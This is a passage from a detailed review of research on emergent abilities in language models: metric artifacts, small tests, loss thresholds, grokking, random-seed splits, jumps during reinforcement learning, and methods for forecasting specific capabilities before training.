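So marking alone cannot turn a slow fall in loss into a sudden rise in accuracy. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions. If every sum is equally hard, those scores correspond to losses of about 2.5 and 0.22 on the whole answer, so the loss fell 11-fold while training compute rose about 14-fold. If the loss had fallen as slowly as in the round-number scaling law used earlier, with an exponent of 0.1, the largest GPT-3 would have scored about 14%. All-or-nothing marking can explain why the smaller models appeared unable to add, but not why the largest one improved so much faster at addition than models generally improve at predicting text.

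### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used the p^L argument to explain many of the jumps on record. They blamed mainly the choice of metric, and secondarily tests too small to measure weak models. If they were right, three things should happen:

1. Changing from an all-or-nothing metric to one that gives partial credit should reveal smooth improvement.
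2. Keeping the harsh metric but asking many more questions should reveal that small models score above zero, and improve smoothly.
3. As answers get longer, accuracy should fall roughly geometrically, and the number of wrong tokens should rise roughly in proportion.

They tested these predictions on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models OpenAI then offered to the public. When they marked answers by exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump. When they re-marked the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer), performance improved steadily. With extra test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Answer length also affected both metrics roughly as predicted.

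This is good evidence that the small models had some ability the original tests had missed. It is weaker evidence that ability grew smoothly with size, because the two largest of the four models had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Neither metric could detect a sudden change between those sizes.

The third prediction also fits only loosely. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives few-shot scores, where the model first sees a few worked examples, of 100%, 80.4%, 25.5% and 9.3% for sums of two-, three-, four- and five-digit numbers. A score of 80.4% on three digits implies about 93% accuracy per digit, which would give about 75% on four digits and 70% on five. The actual scores are far lower, so each digit must also have been harder to get right in longer sums. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

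Multiple-choice marking can also produce a jump, as exact match can. It gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, suppose successively larger models give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. The first two models score 0 and the last two score 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the right option, falls steadily from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16. Averaging over many questions makes the jump more gradual, but the average still jumps if the probabilities on many questions pass 0.5 at about the same model size.

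Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for this pattern in BIG-Bench. Using an automatic measure of sudden improvement, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's contributors preferred. They also checked the list that Wei had compiled by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, where more than 92% of the claimed abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. When they used the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

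The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. Re-marking LaMDA's answers is the more convincing test because the models and tasks stay the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues also worried that researchers had searched so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would show a jump by chance. They counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. They give the total as a million, but the worry is reasonable at either number.

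Wei and colleagues had already addressed part of this argument by scoring three of their tasks with several metrics that give credit for partly correct text, and the jumps remained. However, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can also be harsh. Standard BLEU compares runs of one to four words and multiplies the results together, so the three-word sentence "hello there general" scores zero even against an identical reference, because it contains no four-word run. In simulations, small increases in the error rate per token also made ROUGE fall sharply. Wei and colleagues' check therefore rules out less than it seemed to, but it also included a third partial-credit metric, BLEURT, to which this criticism does not apply.

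As a final test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a model classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but finding out whether one did so in a particular language-model result requires re-scoring that result.

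In 2026, Alpay and Alakkad found the same pattern in a group of recent language models. On a task where several fields all had to be right, exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly across the group. Unlike the GPT-3 versions, these models came from different developers, so they may differ in much more than scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, a narrower conclusion than their title might suggest. They said they were not denying that language models can have emergent abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, similarly finds that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and within single training runs.

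### Small tests and missing sizes

A short test can also hide early progress. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.5%, as in the table above at 90% accuracy per token. The chance that it fails every question on a 100-question test is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Most such tests would record a score of zero, and a reader might conclude that the model could not do the task. A tester needs about 600 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

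Multiple-choice tests have a related problem, because guessing earns points. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, but luck typically moves the result by about four percentage points either way. A real improvement from 25% to 28% would be hard to distinguish from luck. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six tasks, and one of them, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so each question is worth about three percentage points.

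Testers can ask for more answers to each question instead of writing more questions. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer each question repeatedly until they succeeded, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Small models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. One task was guessing a film from a string of emojis, which other researchers had cited as an example of emergence. Even the largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters, succeeded on only about 0.26% of attempts on this task, so a 100-question test would probably have scored every model they trained at zero. The method does not suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing will soon guess correctly.

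Gaps between model sizes have the opposite effect on a graph. Small tests make the flat part look flatter, while missing sizes make the rise look steeper. The training compute that Wei and colleagues list shows how large the gaps were:

| Model family | Second-largest model (FLOP) | Largest model (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 |
| Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 |
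| Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 |
| PaLM | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
| LaMDA | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5 |

If accuracy climbed smoothly from 10% to 90% as compute rose 50-fold, the Chinchilla family could have one model before the climb began and the next after it ended, and the graph would show what looks like a vertical step. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a summary of Wei and colleagues' paper, notes that no model improved smoothly on the arithmetic, exam or Word in Context tasks. With such large compute gaps between models, most of the families could hardly have shown smooth improvement even if it was there.

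LaMDA provides the best test of whether wide gaps between model sizes explain the flat stretch, because Google trained 13 sizes and the largest few were only three to five times apart in compute. LaMDA's arithmetic scores still stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute before rising. Wide gaps therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though exact-match scoring could account for the flat stretch.

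### Which score matters for harm?

The Stanford HAI article's answer to the pause letter relies on the inferences that an ability is foreseeable if a metric for it improves smoothly, and that the ability's effects are then foreseeable too. But many harms depend on whether a model gets the whole task right, which is what an all-or-nothing score measures.

An exploit, for example, is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and it may do nothing if a single instruction is wrong. Suppose that an exploit has 50 parts that must all be right. A tester who counts wrong parts will see steady progress, but what matters to the target is whether the exploit works. It also matters how many times the attacker can try:

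| Chance that each part is right | Average wrong parts | Works on a single try | Works at least once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 7.5 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% | nearly 100% |

An attacker who gets one chance, perhaps because a failed attempt alerts the target, becomes dangerous near the bottom of the table. An attacker who can easily retry goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success between the first row and the third, while the average number of mistakes only halves. A tester who gave the model 100 single attempts would probably still record zero successes in the third row. The last column is a worst case because it assumes that tries are independent, and a model may repeat the same mistake about the flaw on every try.

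Other harms grow smoothly. A scam email that is slightly more convincing will fool slightly more people, so a partial-credit score describes the danger quite well. The same can be true of exploits if the person using the model is skilled. An expert who can repair two mistakes gets most of the benefit from an exploit with 48 correct parts out of 50, while a novice gets nothing. The right metric therefore depends on both the task and what the person using the model can fix.

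Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this. They say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they recommend continuous metrics mainly to people who want to forecast how performance will scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise defends them on the grounds that they never told researchers to stop using discontinuous metrics. In their paper on repeated sampling, Hu and colleagues object that a smoother metric does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, the score evaluators care about. The formula p^L does explain how a smooth change can produce that rise. But Hu and colleagues are right that the rise is real, and for an attack that must work completely, changing the scoring rule does not make the rise more gradual.

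A smooth metric can provide early warning. A developer who sees the average number of mistakes fall from ten to five can work out that complete successes will rise, even if every exact-match score so far is zero. The warning may still be imprecise. If the developer can forecast only that the next model will get each of the 50 parts right with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, the forecast probability of complete success ranges from 13% to 36%.

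Partial-credit measures such as edit distance also need a reference answer, but as Hu and colleagues point out, a problem often has several valid solutions. An exploit for a flaw that nobody has found yet has no reference answer, so testers have to use related problems that people have already solved.

A smooth loss curve can also show that models are improving without showing which mistakes they have stopped making. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking GPT-3 models of different sizes for the first and the second president of the United States. The loss on the correct answers improved smoothly with size. But the smallest models gave no president much probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only even larger ones could tell the two questions apart.

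Schaeffer's prediction that people should be able to anticipate advanced AI therefore depends on what they measure. Someone has to choose the dangerous task in advance, find a graded score for it, test enough model sizes to establish a trend, and estimate how many parts of the task a model must get right to cause harm. A developer that runs only pass-or-fail tests will see a sudden jump even if the underlying progress was smooth.

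## Which jumps remain when the scoring changes?

Partial-credit scoring smooths out many reported jumps, but some remain. On certain tests, models score at chance until they reach a threshold, even under continuous metrics. In other experiments, training runs with identical recipes produce models with very different abilities.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them roughly every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models. All the models shared one architecture and one mix of English and Chinese text, so their losses were comparable.

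On eight of the 12 tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly from the start. The other four were the MMLU exam, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K math word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually. The three large models followed the same curve, so scores depended on the loss a model had reached rather than on its size.

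Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the right option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score, which is the squared error summed over all four options, so lower is better, started improving earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not real progress. A model that always answers A with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it knows no more about the questions. A model needs some knowledge to score below 0.75, and models did so only after crossing the threshold.

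This also weakens the best evidence for the metric explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of LaMDA's answers. Du and colleagues suspect that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models came mostly from their becoming less confident in wrong answers.

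The threshold is a bend in the curve, though, not a vertical step. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 1.5 under the round-number scaling law used earlier. Models trained with up to 10²² FLOP would show no sign of it, and it would begin to appear at 10²³. But the next tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.10, so scores might still climb slowly. Du and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that the start of an ability is hard to foresee than that the ability arrives all at once. Du and colleagues also did not try continuous metrics on the word problems, where all-or-nothing marking could explain the flat stretch.

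### How a network can suddenly generalise

Abrupt changes can also happen within one training run. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it five times with different random seeds and studied the text it generated during training. The sharpest change came between epochs 230 and 250 of about 600, when real words began to appear at more regular intervals than chance would produce. Around the same time, the average length of those words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

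Hong and Hong regard their measures as continuous, and so think the metric explanation does not apply. But they counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text, so "yo" was an error and "you" was a success. They also describe the decoding as greedy, which means the model always outputs the most probable next character. A tiny change in probabilities can then change the output completely. The study shows that behaviour can change quickly while loss falls smoothly, but it does not rule out a threshold effect in the measurement.

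Researchers understand another abrupt change, called grokking, much better. *ILDR* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples while still failing on new ones, then abruptly starts getting the new ones right, sometimes thousands of steps later. Researchers first saw this in small transformers learning modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 7 = 3.

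A network can memorise the sums it has seen, but this does not help with any others. It can also learn to add angles. On the clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3. To choose an answer to a + b, the network can score each candidate c by how close it is to the combined angle:

score(c) = cos(2π(a + b − c) / 12)

For 8 + 7, the right answer, 3, scores 1 and its neighbour 4 scores 0.87, so the margin is small. On a second dial, where each number turns the hand five times as far, 3 still scores 1 but 4 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from the two dials gives 3 a total of 2 and 4 a total of 0. Real networks combine several such dials, which produces repeating patterns in their weights. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports these patterns in several kinds of network.

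Once the network has memorised its examples, its training error is close to zero and barely changes the weights. But researchers usually also penalise large weights. The dials handle every sum with the same few weights, so the penalty slowly shifts the network away from memorised answers and towards the dials. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this stage as hidden progress. The dials get stronger while the test score stays flat, and the score jumps when they begin to outweigh what the network memorised. Someone who knew to look for the dials could watch them grow, but a tester who saw only the answers would get little warning of the jump.

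The timing of a jump can be very hard to predict. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats memorising as a state in which the network is stuck until random variation in training frees it. In this theory, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size (the number of examples per training step) divided by the learning rate. In the simplest version, doubling the batch size squares the wait, turning 1,000 steps into a million. The theory comes from a simplified model, but it shows how a small error about training conditions could lead to a huge error in the predicted date of a jump.

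Grokking probably does not explain the thresholds in language models directly. It usually requires many passes through a small dataset, whereas Du and colleagues never repeated 93% of their documents. But language models do sometimes reorganise abruptly. According to a review in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), attention patterns that track syntax appear suddenly during training, and loss then drops.

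### One recipe, two outcomes

Chance can determine whether a network makes such a transition. In one setting in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, only one run in five grokked within 100,000 steps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as replacing all its starting weights.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

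An invented example shows how this can hide a jump. Suppose that a failed run scores 5%, a successful run scores 90%, and larger models succeed more often:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Developer A's only run | Developer B's only run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
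| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at every step, but no single model scores close to 50%. Developer A sees a clean jump at size 3, while Developer B sees an ability appear, vanish and return. In Zhao and colleagues' addition runs, average accuracy likewise rose fairly smoothly with size, while the most common result jumped. Successful runs also first appeared abruptly at a minimum size, well before most runs succeeded.

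They also tested a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced some of its final weights with random ones, using 80 seeds, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs scored near 0% on MMLU and others scored 25% or more. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters. But guessing earns 25%, so the runs differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format, rather than in how well it knew the exam subjects.

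Their grammar experiment is better evidence of a split in understanding. Most of their six-layer models learned the correct rule for turning an English statement into a question and scored 100% on new sentence structures, while others learned to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and scored 0%. By contrast, the language-modelling losses that Zhao and colleagues compared across 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster. A developer could therefore forecast the loss accurately and still not know which rule the next model would learn.

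### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues accept that individual abilities can jump, but Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on the jumps being small, rare and narrow enough for the company to handle. Shah and colleagues expect them to be, because improving at a real task usually requires several abilities, so after a sudden gain in one, the others still limit progress.

People who argue that progress is predictable have good evidence on broad averages. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Another study extrapolated overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 points. An error of 20 points would be a considerable surprise, but it is too small to be a jump from incompetence to mastery.

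Shah and colleagues report that most of the published jumps on single tasks are no larger than 50 percentage points. They found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task chosen because it misled language models. Both gains came with roughly ten times as much training compute or more, and new models rarely use that much more than existing ones. Smaller increases in compute might have shown a more gradual rise. The same applies to GPT-3's gain in three-digit addition, which was also above 50 points.

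Whether a 50-point limit is reassuring depends on the threat. Shah and colleagues argue that the most serious harms require complex plans, and therefore reliable performance. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time would complete a ten-step plan only 0.6% of the time. But a jump from 10% to 60% would matter a great deal to someone who needs only one step to work and can retry it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. They suspect that researchers who find a smooth metric after a jump may be benefiting from hindsight. They also warn that many academic studies vary scale but keep the tools and prompts fixed, so these studies could miss a jump that comes from a better way of using an existing model.

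### Jumps during reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, but developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every attempt fails, the group teaches the model nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that a group of N attempts contains at least one success is:

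1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 1 in 10,000 and N is 16, about one group in 625 contains a success. Each success makes later ones more likely, so training can appear to achieve nothing for a long time before performance improves rapidly.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found this pattern in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with about 4 billion parameters. The model had to write programs for puzzles in a newly invented language, and it solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Training with only pass-or-fail rewards did not help. The researchers then rewarded partly correct programs for a while before returning to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 steps after that return, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. The partial-credit score had levelled off after about 100 steps of the earlier stage, so it would have been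 a poor predictor of when the jump would come.

Shah and colleagues rarely found a move from failure to mastery like this one, which happened without any increase in model size. It involved only one family of puzzles.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, calculated the odds of such a jump. They trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works, such as a key for a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and the model has to switch to another tool after the key fails. The training games rarely showed this switch at the right moment. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning 210 times. In 138 runs, the model did not learn to switch in any of the nine kinds of puzzle. In 53 runs it learned to switch in all nine, and in the other 19 it learned to switch in only some. The researchers measured the exact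 probability the model gave to each tool, so harsh scoring cannot explain the split.

They could estimate a run's chances before it began from the expected number of groups with a successful switch. The chance of learning was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. The number of attempts predicted success less well. When 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4, 9 out of 10 runs succeeded, but only 1 out of 10 did with groups of 256. The larger groups covered just 400 problems, so if the lock has changed in 5% of problems, a switch could succeed in only about 20 of those groups.

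A failed run could also be misleading. When the switch was even rarer, no run learned it on the original budget, and training made the models less likely to try it. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count. A developer who stopped at the original budget might have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach this skill.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain why progress is sometimes smooth instead. Their theory concerns problems that require many steps in sequence. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 6% of four-step problems but almost no 40-step ones. If practice on four-step problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve 43% of eight-step problems and can start learning from those. If the training problems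 cover a gradual range of difficulty, each level prepares the model for the next and progress is steady. If they go straight from four steps to 40, progress stalls for a long time and then jumps. Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained models on multiplication with different mixes of number lengths.

### From small models to frontier systems

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Du and colleagues trained their largest model with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. Leading models now score so high on MMLU and GSM8K that these tests are of little use for measuring them. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that further thresholds exist at larger scales.

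Random variation may matter less for abilities that a model has mastered. In the MMLU experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently learned what the smaller Qwen model learned only sometimes. Frontier models could still learn tasks at the edge of their abilities in some training runs and not others, but repeating the 80-seed experiment to find out would cost $40 billion at the $500 million per run that Bengio and colleagues reported.

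The reinforcement-learning results probably apply more widely, at least in outline. The 35-group figure is specific to one puzzle world and one recipe, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 85 million parameters. But a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO nothing to learn from, however large the model is. Frontier developers train on many kinds of problem at once, so under Huang and colleagues' theory we would expect fairly steady progress overall, with jumps in skills that have few easier problems leading up to them.

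Developers can also cause a jump by changing the training data. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a search problem that it initially never solved. Several more sophisticated training methods did not help. When the researchers added easier examples and kept the original algorithm, the model eventually learned the hard problem too.

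## How well can a specific ability be forecast before a model is trained?

Developers can forecast a specific ability fairly well if their smaller models already show some of it and the training recipe stays the same. Forecasting is much harder when the smaller models score zero, though two newer methods work around this by giving those models extra help with the task.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

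The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to the losses of models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results, it very accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data.

It also forecast part of a coding test called HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python programs. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and fitted a power law:

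−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. The logarithm gives a rise from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as a rise from 10% to 100%, so the formula can measure progress in weak models. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

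This time the smaller models had used up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to show, and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

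OpenAI made this forecast in advance, over a large range of compute. But the 15 problems it left out were where a sudden new ability was most likely to show up. OpenAI also forecast averages over groups of problems, and it noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and the person wins. The right answer is still no, because the bet loses $85 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the worked examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so a model could wrongly learn to judge by the result. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse. Extending that trend would have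 led people to expect even worse results from GPT-4, but it got nearly every question right.

### From compute to a score

OpenAI published few details of its smaller models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a similar formula in the open. They work at Apple, and they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. Their law relates a benchmark score Q directly to compute:

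−ln(Q) = A / C^α

They fit A and α separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first subtract the score expected from guessing and rescale, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%.

Suppose that a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 10% on a test and one trained with 10²² FLOP scores 20%. Then −ln(Q) has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61, which is a fall of 30%, and the law says that each further tenfold increase in compute will cut it by another 30%:

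| Training compute (FLOP) | −ln(Q) | Score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 10% | measured |
| 10²² | 1.61 | 20% | measured |
| 10²³ | 1.12 | 32% | forecast |
| 10²⁴ | 0.79 | 46% | forecast |

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K math word problems.

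Earlier researchers mostly made forecasts in two steps. They predicted a loss from compute, often the loss on the correct answers to the test, and then predicted the score from that loss using a straight line or an S-shaped curve. The second step can magnify a small error in the first. Suppose a model scores 50% at a certain loss, and the S-curve is so steep there that lowering the loss by just 0.02 raises the score to 60%. A loss prediction that is off by 0.02, which would normally be very good, then produces a 10-point error in the score. When Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods on their own data, the two-step versions were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, and the direct law by 1.5.

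Multiple-choice tests create another difficulty for the two-step route. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces it to the probability that models assign to wrong options. A model might raise the probability of the right option from 30% to 35%, which lowers its loss. But if it also raises the probability of one wrong option from 25% to 40%, its answer changes from right to wrong, and a forecaster who tracks only the right option will miss the change.

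### Why do studies disagree about how often this works?

Krajewski and colleagues say their results challenge the view that scores on particular tasks are unpredictable. The main evidence for that view is the 2025 reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, which found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Four differences explain most of the disagreement.

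- **Training data.** Krajewski and colleagues kept the mix of data fixed within each fit. Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on different data, and found that which of two training datasets looked better for a conversational question-answering test depended on the text they used to measure loss.
- **Choice of tasks.** Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks and used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. This removes the flat stretch that makes some abilities hard to foresee. The 46 tasks include some from BIG-Bench, the source of many of the best-known jumps.
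- **What counts as predictable.** Lourie and colleagues looked for scores that form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. The Apple formula can itself bend into an S-shape, so it can fit some curves that would fail the straight-line test.
- **Distance.** A forecast over a 6.7-fold increase in compute covers about 14 months of progress if the compute of frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year. A forecaster who wants to look further ahead can't rely on the 2-point average error.

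Some irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a smooth curve in the other. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. One study found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because its models' losses were too similar to show one.

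The Apple results also depend on the mix of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on general web text alone, the law still worked for eight tasks, but scores on maths and code stayed at chance. They acknowledge this limit, and say that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

So a developer that controls its own training recipe has good reason to trust a forecast for a familiar test about a year ahead. An outsider who doesn't know the recipe, or who picks an unfamiliar task, has much less reason to trust one. The evidence is thinnest for difficult tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested earlier methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming.

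### Learning from other developers' models

Few organisations can afford to train dozens of models to fit one curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that others had already released. Compute alone is a poor guide across developers, because some get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Their method works like this:

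1. Collect the scores of many models on several standard benchmarks. They used 77 models from 21 families.
2. Look for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between models. Three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasises mathematical and coding tests, and the third mainly reflects programming.
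3. Take the task to be forecast and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on it from the model's position on the three dimensions.
4. Within one family of models, relate those positions to compute. In most families the first dimension rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested it on 30 larger ones. For arithmetic, they had to lower the limit to a quarter of that, because many models under the original limit were already nearly perfect. On all four tasks, the curves were smooth and predicted the stronger models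 well, much better than curves based on compute alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and found that September that the predictions were still accurate for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

This is strong evidence that these four abilities are not isolated surprises, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast them before training the models. Ruan and colleagues placed each large model on the three dimensions using its actual scores on the standard benchmarks, which a developer learns only once the model exists. They also used weaker models' results to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would act as an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps), but this prediction too relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. A forecast made before training would have to predict such scores first, and any error in those predictions would carry into the forecast.

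The method also needs some weaker models that do slightly better than chance on the target task, because there is no curve to fit if they all score zero.

### Tasks that small models cannot do yet

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to get information from models that still score at chance on a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they fine-tuned such models, which means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples raises that loss further.

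They describe a model's score with a line that is flat until the loss L falls to a certain point E, and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at the floor and A is the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning on D examples moves the starting point according to

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

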